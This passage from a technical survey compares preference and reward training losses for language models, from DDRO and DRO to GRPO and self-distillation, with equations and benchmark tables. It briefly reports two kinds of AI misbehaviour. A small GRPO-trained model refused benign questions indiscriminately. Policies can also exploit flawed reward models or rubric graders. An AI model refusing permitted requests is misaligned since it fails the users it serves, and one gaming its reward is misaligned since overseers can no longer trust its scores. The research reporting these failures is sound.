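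The requirement that probabilities sum to one limits the error. With the same three answers and approval rates, the target is still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the dataset's average is 50%, the prompt is harder than average and the best valid policy is 0.71, 0.22 and 0.07. If the average is 15%, the prompt is easier than average and the best valid policy is 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14. RDRO therefore gives the best answer too much probability on hard prompts and too little on easy ones. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that a constant α is a limitation and suggest using a small model to estimate a separate value for each prompt.

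The mixture also assumes that the reference model wrote the labelled answers, which was not the case in the experiments with DDRO and RDRO. One of the main datasets, UF-G, contains GPT-3.5's answers from UltraFeedback, while the models in training belong to the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The loss still has a sensible effect, because it raises the probability of answers in proportion to how much more common they are among GPT-3.5's good answers than among all its answers. But the theorem's guarantee of convergence to the good answers no longer holds, and the policy converges neither to GPT-3.5's good answers nor to the good part of its own reference model's output.

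### Results on unpaired and paired data

Higuchi and Suzuki trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B on UF-G, with at most one labelled answer per prompt. On LLaMA, DDRO scored 9.9% on GSM8K, against 8.2% for BCO and 5.9% for KTO. It was also slightly ahead on TruthfulQA for all four models. The Pythia scores on GSM8K are close to zero, and those on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are close to random guessing, so neither helps much in comparing the methods. On AlpacaEval, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged open-ended answers, KTO won 66% to 74% of comparisons and DDRO won 53% to 60%. This is by far the largest difference between those two methods in the results, though Higuchi and Suzuki call it a slight lead for KTO.

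Takahashi and colleagues used newer models, all of which had already had instruction training, and repeated every run three times. On AlpacaEval, with answers from GPT-4 Turbo as the opposition and a correction for length, the win rates after training on UF-G were:

| Method | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Qwen 3B (%) | Llama 3B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
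| RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |

RDRO leads on every model, with a clear margin on the two Llama models. KTO easily beat DDRO in the earlier AlpacaEval tests but is now far behind on Llama 8B. The learning rate may explain part of the reversal. Higuchi and Suzuki gave KTO a rate ten times DDRO's, as KTO's inventors advise, whereas Takahashi and colleagues used DDRO's low rate for all the methods.

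Something also seems to have gone wrong when KTO was used to train Llama 8B on UF-G. The model scored 19.0% on the reasoning test BBH, against 61.5% with DDRO and 70.1% with RDRO. With KTO on the other dataset, the same model reached 66.8%. RDRO's 8-point lead over KTO on AlpacaEval is therefore weaker evidence for RDRO than its 1.6-point lead over DDRO. Takahashi and colleagues give no AlpacaEval scores for the models before training, so the table shows how the methods compare but not whether any of them improved the models.

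The training curves for Llama 8B fit the theory better. Under DDRO, the log-ratios of both good and bad answers moved far from zero. Under RDRO they moved less, while the gap between good and bad answers kept growing. RDRO's gradients were larger than those of smoothed DDRO and KTO, so its advantage is avoiding explosions and excessive drift rather than making small updates.

The other dataset, MIX-14K, comes from splitting 6,750 comparisons into single labels, so every prompt has one good and one bad answer. This made it possible to train DPO on the original pairs.

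| Method | Labels | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Qwen 3B (%) | Llama 3B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | single | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| DDRO | single | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| RDRO | single | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| DPO | pairs | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

DPO beat RDRO on both Qwen models, by 3.6 points on the larger one, but lost to it on both Llama models. RDRO's advantage over DDRO almost disappeared. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both good and bad answers to every prompt makes the task easier for all the methods, which leaves less room for a better loss to improve the results.

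They set α to the share of good labels, 0.39 on UF-G and 0.5 on MIX-14K, and then tried other values. On UF-G, RDRO beat DDRO at every value tested. This helps developers, who rarely know the true share. Because RDRO is guaranteed to converge to p₊ only when α is correct, the result also suggests that its higher scores come mainly from its limited, stable updates rather than from that guarantee.

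## Numerical scores and automatic checks

A thumbs-up records that an answer was good enough, while a score from 1 to 10 also records how good it was. For the optimal policy, every scored answer satisfies

β · log-ratio = r(x,y) − β · log Z(x).

A developer who knew Z(x) could therefore train on single answers by ordinary regression, moving each log-ratio towards a known number. Otherwise, the developer has to learn Z(x), change the reward so that Z(x) can be computed, estimate it from several scores, or update the policy by a rule that doesn't use it.

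### Learning the constant with a second network

Richemond, Tang and colleagues proposed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. DRO replaces β · log Z(x) with a value function V(x), the output of a separate network, and minimises the squared error in the equation:

½ · E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β · log-ratio)²]

The policy and the value network train together on a fixed set of scored answers. Two unknowns in one equation might seem to leave the solution open, but V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the loss is zero for all of them, then

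π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(−V(x)/β).

Summing over all answers gives 1 = Z(x) · exp(−V(x)/β), so V(x) must equal β · log Z(x) and the policy must be π*. The proof requires data that include every answer the reference model could give.

The earlier example has three answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. If the data come from the reference model, the best V at the start of training is the average reward, 0.7. The loss then pushes A's probability up strongly, B's up slightly and C's down. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the best V rises to log Z = 1.027 at the optimum, and B's target (its reward minus V) falls from 0.3 to −0.027.

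In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a number from all the rewards for a prompt only reduces noise, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own answers is zero. DRO's answers come from a fixed dataset, where that average may not be zero, so an error in V, the number DRO subtracts, changes the policy that training converges to.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two T5 models and used PaLM 2 as judge.

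| Comparison | 770 million parameters (% won) | 3 billion parameters (% won) |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against supervised fine-tuning | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| KTO against supervised fine-tuning | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4 | 57.5 |

KTO needs good and bad labels, so Richemond and colleagues labelled an answer good if it scored above the average of its batch. This discarded the size of each score and left KTO with less information to learn from in this comparison. They also found that KTO did best at β = 5, the largest of the three values they tried, so a larger value might have improved its results further.

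The design of the value network had a large effect on DRO's performance. In shorter runs, DRO won 76.6% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning when the policy and the value function were separate networks, and 55.5% when they shared one. With separate networks but a single value for the whole batch, it won 72.1%. Using a separate value for each prompt therefore helped, but less than separating the networks did.

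These runs do not test one weakness of DRO. If every prompt in the data has only one answer, the value network V(x) could bring the loss to zero by memorising each answer's score, without changing the policy. V(x) has to generalise from similar prompts to prevent this. UltraFeedback has several scored answers per prompt, so V(x) alone could not fit all the scores.

### Replacing a score by its rank

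Matrenok and colleagues avoid the second network by changing the reward. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each score with q, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are negligible, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so averaging e^(q/β) over those answers gives

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

The loss is DRO's squared error with q as the reward and this constant in place of the value function. At β = 0.1, β · log Z is 0.770, and the targets are as follows:

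| Rank q | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.90 | 1.30 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 0.77 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.50 | −2.70 | 0.07 times as likely |

An average answer should become much rarer, and the best answer should become only about 1/β times (here ten times) as likely as under the reference model. The resulting policy resembles sampling 1/β + 1 answers (here eleven) from the reference model and returning the best one. Ranking discards the distance between scores, so the top answer gets the same target whether it beats the rest narrowly or by a wide margin.

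The formula fails when rewards have only two values. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are correct. Correct answers have q = 1, and wrong ones have q = 0.9 because 90% of answers score no higher. According to the table, wrong answers would then become 3.7 times as likely as under the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for rewards with few possible values, which computes Z(x) as a direct sum. In this example, it makes correct answers 2.3 times as likely and wrong ones 0.85 times as likely.

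In practice, q is estimated from 1 to 20 reference answers per prompt. With only one, q is 1 if the training answer scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a pairwise comparison judged by the scorer. The loss still trains on one answer at a time, and the estimate is right on average. For their main results, Matrenok and colleagues used one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air, a dataset written by a stronger model than the ones they trained, and three on UltraFeedback.

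For chat, they took scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. For LeetCode programming problems, the score was the share of tests a program passed. They trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on separate data. SimPO, in the table below, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. The chat columns give AlpacaEval 2 win rates corrected for length.

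| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air (%) | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback (%) | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air (%) | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback (%) | Llama 8B, LeetCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

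QRPO leads clearly for Llama on UltraFeedback, and elsewhere matches or slightly beats the best pairwise method. The scores also affected answer length. ArmoRM's designers trained it not to favour long answers. The QRPO and REBEL policies, which learned directly from its scores, showed little preference for length, while DPO and SimPO, which learned from preferences derived from the same scores, favoured longer answers. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that turning scores into preferences loses the correction for length.

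### Estimating the constant from several scored answers

UltraFeedback and similar datasets have several scores for each prompt, which is enough for a rough estimate of Z(x). Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, average exp(r/α) over the K scored answers, where α is the strength of the KL penalty. They build two losses on this estimate. Both use the weights

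w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α),

which are positive and add up to one.

InfoNCA trains the policy to reproduce these weights when it compares the K answers with one another. If K = 2 and α approaches zero, all the weight goes to the higher-scoring answer, and the loss becomes DPO's. InfoNCA shares DPO's drawback that the log-ratios of all the answers can fall by the same amount without changing the loss.

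NCA treats each answer separately. It trains a classifier to tell whether an answer came from the optimal policy or from the reference model, and the policy's scaled log-ratio f again serves as the classifier's score:

−Σ_i [w_i · log σ(f_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−f_i)]

This is GSIL's logistic loss, but where GSIL needs demonstrations as examples of good answers, NCA reuses the reference model's answers and gives more weight to those with high scores. As in GSIL, f must be "self-normalized". The plain log-ratio meets this condition, but scaling it generally breaks it.

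If the reference model in the running example writes A once, B once and C twice, the estimate of Z at α = 1 is (7.39 + 2.72 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.03, while the true value is 2.79. The loss then moves A's log-ratio towards 2 − log 3.03 = 0.89 instead of 0.97, and the other two targets are also too low by 0.08. No weight can exceed one, so no target can exceed log K, and with four answers the best one should become at most four times as likely as under the reference model. With a single answer, the weight is one and the target is zero whatever the score. So although NCA has a separate term for each answer, it cannot learn from a prompt with only one scored answer.

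Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four scored answers per prompt. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and NCA 7.52, against 7.34 for DPO and 7.12 for KTO. NCA's answers won 59.4% of direct comparisons with DPO's. But a version of DPO trained on three pairs per prompt won 58.1%, so much of the gain may come from using all four answers rather than from the scores. Models other than the one being trained wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so averaging over those answers estimates a different constant from the one in the derivation.

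### Sampling from the current policy

All the methods above aim at the formula for π*, which contains Z(x). Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward in small steps. If the policy writes its own training answers, the gradient of its average reward is

∇E[r(x,y)] = E[r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)],

which contains no normalising constant. The constant is still part of the eventual optimum under a KL penalty, but nobody has to compute it. The price is that the policy must keep generating new answers throughout training.

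The reward can come from a program that checks the final answer to a math problem against a known solution, or runs tests on the model's code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way of using such rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, it first appeared in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a mathematical model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a value network to predict the average reward for a prompt. GRPO does without that network and samples G answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

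A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

GRPO applies A_i to every token of the answer. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives the full objective, which for each token is

min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL.

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy that generated the answer, so ρ is 1 at the start of an update. Raising ρ above 1 + ε for a token in a good answer, or lowering it below 1 − ε for a token in a bad answer, does not improve the objective further. The last term penalises distance from the reference model.

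### Eight answers, two of them correct

Suppose a policy answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 · 6)/8 = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Write s₊ for the average of ∇log π over the two correct answers and s₋ for the average over the six wrong ones. Leaving out the KL penalty, the first update is

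(2 · 1.73 · s₊ − 6 · 0.58 · s₋)/8 = 0.433 · (s₊ − s₋).

Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives twelve pairs, and s₊ − s₋ is the average difference over them. GRPO therefore makes the same update as a loss that raises the correct answer and lowers the wrong one in every pair, with a weight of 0.036 per pair. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this in general for two-valued rewards and shows that DPO's gradient has the same form. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, while GRPO weights all pairs in a group equally. Subtracting the mean thus reintroduces a comparison between answers to the same prompt, although nobody stated a preference and the checker judged each answer alone.

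DPO needs a second answer to cancel log Z(x), but GRPO compares answers to reduce noise. Without subtracting the mean, rewards of 1 and 0 would give an update that raises the probability of the two correct answers and ignores the six wrong ones. That update points in the same direction on average but is much noisier. Anything that predicts the mean reward can replace the group. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO with a value network and trains on one answer per prompt.

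A method that compares responses within a group can learn only from groups whose rewards differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with two-valued rewards, the multiplier of s₊ − s₋ equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table also includes Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier in Dr. GRPO |
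|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight wrong answers because it scores each answer relative to the group's average, whereas KTO would lower the probability of all eight. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight will contain only wrong answers. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded success rates on 215,608 math problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more.

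Unlike subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation changes the goal of training. Without the division, training raises the success rate p. With the division and large groups, training instead raises 2 · arcsin √p, which gives very hard and very easy problems more influence. On the same math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the most extreme ones account for 24.7% of the total gradient weight with the division and 13.9% without it.

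*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a study, "It Takes Two", in which groups of two answers did as well as groups of sixteen. If one answer is correct and the other is wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1, so the update is almost identical to DPO's on a single pair. The guide recommends groups of two only for problems that the policy solves 30% to 70% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, fewer than one pair in ten would contain both a correct and a wrong answer.

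### How far checkable rewards reach

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with GRPO and simple rules that checked the accuracy and format of its answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers avoided a neural reward model because they found that the policy might exploit the reward model's mistakes in large-scale training. They also abandoned attempts to score each step of the reasoning because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct.

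By 2026, verifiable rewards had become a standard method for mathematics and programming, and Yin and colleagues credit them with much of the recent progress in reasoning. They also measured how well the gains carry over to conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. Their reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on human preferences. They tested math with MATH500 and the harder AIME, and chat with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which another language model judged.

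| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | HumanEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half math with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

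Training on math with a checker also improved programming and conversation, but the resulting model's AlpacaEval score was less than half that of a model trained on chat prompts with a reward model. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still scored lower than the chat-trained model, at 30.3%.

More surprisingly, the reward model nearly matched the checker on mathematics, even with chat prompts alone, though the checker was still ahead on AIME. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may detect some correct reasoning. The runs lasted only 60 rounds of sampling and updating, so they do not show that a reward model could replace a checker in the long runs where DeepSeek feared exploitation.

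Automatic checks need an exact answer to check against. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes extending them to image tasks that have exact answers, such as counting objects and reading text. An open question about medicine does not have one, because a good reply has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe at once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common substitute, in which a rubric lists criteria for each prompt and a language model marks whether an answer meets each one. GRPO can use the sum of the marks as a reward, but the policy then learns to satisfy the grading model, which may accept answers that a stronger judge would reject.

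Where a checker exists, it usually tests only the outcome, so a correct final answer earns full reward even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics can penalise such reasoning. It also reports that one project got better results by using checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

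### Ratio losses on scored samples

The losses for good and bad labels can also use rewards if something divides the samples into two classes. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, let the policy write a group of answers, as in GRPO, and treat those with above-average rewards as good and the rest as bad. They then apply a loss that estimates a divergence between the two classes. Writing u for β times the log-ratio, the version based on KL divergence has these terms, apart from weights:

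good answer: −u

bad answer: e^(u−1)

The loss steadily raises the probability of good answers, and lowers the probability of bad ones less strongly as they become rarer. Each answer's weight combines the size of its advantage with a correction for how likely the policy was to write it. In long answers, log-probabilities can differ by far more than rewards do, so the correction may outweigh the reward.

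Haldar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, the best policy in each round gives no probability to answers that scored below the previous policy's average. In the running example, the average reward is 0.7, so C disappears after one round. The average then lies between 1 and 2, so B disappears after the next round and only A remains. This happens for any β, whereas the KL-penalised objective at β = 1 would keep B at 29% and C at 18%. With unlimited samples, f-GRPO therefore maximises the reward without the restraint that the KL penalty normally provides, which is useful when a checker is exact but risky when the reward has flaws.

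The experiments fit this reading. On math problems with exact checks, f-GRPO did slightly better than GRPO. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the LIMR dataset scored 60.6% on MATH500 with GRPO and between 61.2% and 61.9% with the six versions of f-GRPO. On safety, where the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons, both methods did badly. Each score below is an average of resistance to harmful requests and general usefulness, and the ranges cover the six divergences.

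| Training signal | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, GRPO | 16.8 | 38.2 |
| Learned reward, f-GRPO | 26.8–35.0 | 37.0–54.6 |
| Preference data only | 40.7–57.1 | 51.2–66.1 |
| Half learned reward, half preference data | 41.2–55.4 | 53.3–66.3 |

The smaller GRPO model had learned to refuse indiscriminately. When asked how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, it replied that it could not support violations of human rights. f-HAL, the hybrid in the last row, adds a loss on fixed preferred and rejected answers to the loss on the policy's own samples, and the model trained with it answered the question properly. For the smaller model, however, training on the fixed answers alone did about as well, so in f-HAL they mainly limited the damage from the learned reward.

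### A marginal likelihood that reduces to fine-tuning

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose another way to avoid Z(x). Their method, MMPO, starts from the objective

log Σ_y π(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)), where R(x,y) = r(x,y) + β · log π_ref(y|x).

The sum weights each answer's probability by its reward. It has no normalising constant because Najafi and Fyshe dropped the part of the KL penalty that keeps the policy varied. If the sum is taken literally, the best policy always gives the single answer with the highest R.

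MMPO then approximates the sum with two answers from a preference pair, so it is a method for pairwise data. With s_w and s_l as the values of log π + R for the preferred and rejected answers, the approximate objective is log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)). Maximising it pushes both answers up, including the rejected one. Najafi and Fyshe add a term like DPO's to separate them, and their published code minimises

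−log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) − log σ(s_w − s_l).

But log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) equals s_w − log σ(s_w − s_l), so the two logistic terms cancel and the loss reduces to −s_w. In the code, R contains only fixed settings and the reference model's log-probabilities, none of which depend on the policy. The loss is therefore −log π(y_w|x) plus a constant, and minimizing it is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

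The rejected answers and β therefore have no effect on training, which explains why Najafi and Fyshe found MMPO much less sensitive to β than DPO. This also contradicts their explanation that MMPO succeeds by implicitly optimising preferences. Their results, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, are better read as evidence that fine-tuning on good answers can compete with DPO while preserving more of a model's general abilities.

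### Comparisons hidden inside the scores

A score for one answer often comes from comparisons between answers. Most reward models in RLHF, including the one Yin and colleagues used, learn from pairs of answers. Once trained, they score one answer at a time, so a policy can train on the scores without a second answer to compare, but the scores still depend on the Bradley–Terry model used to fit the pairs.

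Such a score has no fixed zero because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards. A score of 2 may mean a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that developers therefore cannot set a reliable threshold for acceptable answers. Using a shared cutoff to turn the scores into good and bad labels, as Richemond and colleagues did for KTO, can mislabel all the answers to a prompt.

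The methods that use the scores directly are safer against an offset shared by all of a prompt's scores. The offset cancels in NCA's weights, leaves QRPO's ranks unchanged and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. DRO's value function can also absorb it, but it must then learn an arbitrary number for each prompt.

Other scores come from absolute ratings. ArmoRM was trained by regression on such ratings, including the ones GPT-4 supplied for UltraFeedback. Researchers disagree about whether ratings or comparisons are easier to obtain. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that comparisons are easier to collect and less noisy than ratings. Richemond and colleagues call comparisons expensive and unnatural. The disagreement probably comes from who gives the feedback, since a product's users can click on a single answer while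 paid raters can study two side by side.

Viano and colleagues use both. Their method RDPO subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the gap in log-ratios inside the DPO loss:

−log σ(β · [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l] − (β/β₁) · [rating of y_w − rating of y_l])

A small β₁ gives the ratings more influence. The loss requires a wider separation between two answers when their ratings are far apart, whereas plain DPO treats small and large rating gaps the same.

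Ratings help most when one answer is much better than the other. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 5 gives the better answer a 99.3% chance of winning, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. It would take hundreds of comparisons to distinguish these gaps using choices alone, but one rating of each answer would be enough if the ratings were accurate. Known error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and Viano and colleagues prove that accurate rating gaps remove that growth. RDPO's win rates, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, were higher than those of methods that used only preferences and of one that used only ratings.

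## Written feedback as a training signal

A comment such as "the second step divides by zero" contains more information than a failing grade, but a loss cannot use it directly. Methods that learn from comments rely on the fact that language models can often already improve an answer after reading criticism of it. Training then has to teach the model to write the better answer without the comment. It can use the revised answer, the original answer together with its comment, or the change that the comment makes to the model's probabilities.

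### Revising the answer and imitating the revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, fine-tune a model on revisions. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), has four steps:

1. A model writes an answer y₀ to the prompt x.
2. A person writes a comment f on it.
3. A model with x, y₀ and f in its prompt writes five revisions, and a language model picks the one that best follows the comment, y₁.
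4. Training lowers −log π(y₁|x), with neither y₀ nor f in the prompt.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The comment affects the loss only through y₁, and nothing pushes y₀ down.

Annotators commented on the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts, and Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on summaries revised using those comments. Judges ranked the resulting model's summaries above human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on human-written summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the advantage over fine-tuning on human-written summaries could be due to chance.

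When the model revised a summary without seeing a comment, the revision beat the original 59.4% of the time. With the comment, the figure was 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from writing a second draft. The comment made more difference to whether the model fixed the fault it identified, which happened in 49.6% of cases with the comment and 30.8% without it.

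*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The policy answers, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes its first answers more like its second ones.

### Learning which answers earn which comments

A model can also learn from the original answer, good or bad, if the comment goes into the prompt. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a feedback-conditional policy with the loss

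−log π(y|x,c),

where c is the comment that answer y received. When the model is in use, the developer puts a favourable comment in the prompt, and the model writes the kind of answer that earns such comments.

By Bayes' rule, the optimum is

π(y|x,c) = π_ref(y|x) · p(c|x,y) / p(c|x),

where p(c|x,y) is the probability that a reviewer writes c about y. This is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward log p(c|x,y) at β = 1, and p(c|x) is its normalising constant. Nobody has to compute that constant, because the loss trains a distribution that already sums to one.

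In the earlier example, the reference model gave three answers with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and raters approved of them 90%, 30% and 6% of the time. If the only possible comments are "good" and "bad", a model trained on them and asked for a "good" answer ideally gives the three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone has the same optimum. Longer comments could offer more, since a model trained on "correct but wordy" and "concise but wrong" might write an answer that is both correct and concise.

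In a second stage, the model answers under favourable comments, a reviewer comments on the new answers, and training continues on these answers and comments. For a fixed favourable comment, each exact round multiplies the policy by p(c|x,y) again. After one more round, the three probabilities become 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, so repetition has the same effect as a smaller β. This may explain an instability that Luo and colleagues report. Answers kept getting shorter when the favourable comments included praise for concision, and the researchers had to filter such comments out.

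In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on math problems with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. Its average accuracy on five math tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4%. The comment in the prompt strongly affected accuracy. On MATH500, one trained model solved 68.5% of problems when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given a damning one.

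Despite the paper's title, Luo and colleagues used scores and correctness labels to prepare their data. They kept only problems with both correct and incorrect attempts, took one of each, and used the reviewer's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

### The model with the comment as teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use one network in two roles. The student answers the prompt x. The teacher is the same network with the feedback f added to its prompt, and it writes nothing. It only recomputes the probability of each token in the student's answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), minimises

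Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the answer up to token t and no gradient passes through the teacher. Each token the student wrote then gets a push of

log π(y_t|x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t|x, y_<t).

This method can single out a mistake, whereas GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B had written a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher lowered the probability of the code that set the end of the range and left most of the rest unchanged.

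SDPO's notation resembles that of Luo and colleagues, but the comment has the opposite role. Their feedback-conditional policy, when prompted with "divides by zero", should write answers that divide by zero. In SDPO, the prompt includes the comment as criticism of a failed attempt, and the model should write a correct solution.

The main experiment used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A failed program returned its error message, such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful solutions, which is close to ILF, reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers.

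Error messages alone do not account for this result. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher's prompt also contained that solution. Hübotter and colleagues varied what the teacher could read:

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training (%) | Student's accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| error message | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| a successful attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
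| both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| both, and the student's own attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Adding the error message to a successful attempt barely changed how well the teacher solved problems but raised the student's score by almost six points. A comment can evidently help locate a mistake even when it does not help the model write a correct answer.

### The log-ratio is a density-ratio reward

Hold one comment f fixed, and let π_s be the model without it. Adding up the token log-ratios over a whole answer gives

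r(x,y) = log[ π(y|x,f) / π_s(y|x) ].

This is the density-ratio reward of Xiao and colleagues, with the commented model in place of the demonstrators, so at β = 1 the normalising constant is again one and the optimal policy is the commented model itself. Suppose the comment warns against dividing by zero, as answer C does:

| Answer | Without comment | With comment | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
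| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.916 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.288 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −1.609 |

Unlike GSIL, this method needs no classifier to estimate the ratio, because a computer can look up both probabilities.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, derive the same reward for a teacher that reads a demonstration. They assume that this teacher approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, then solve for the reward. The assumption looked reasonable on a test of choosing the right software tool, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. They drop β from the formula, arguing that scaling a reward does not change the best policy, but under a KL penalty it does. At β = 0.5, the constant in the table above would be 1.80.

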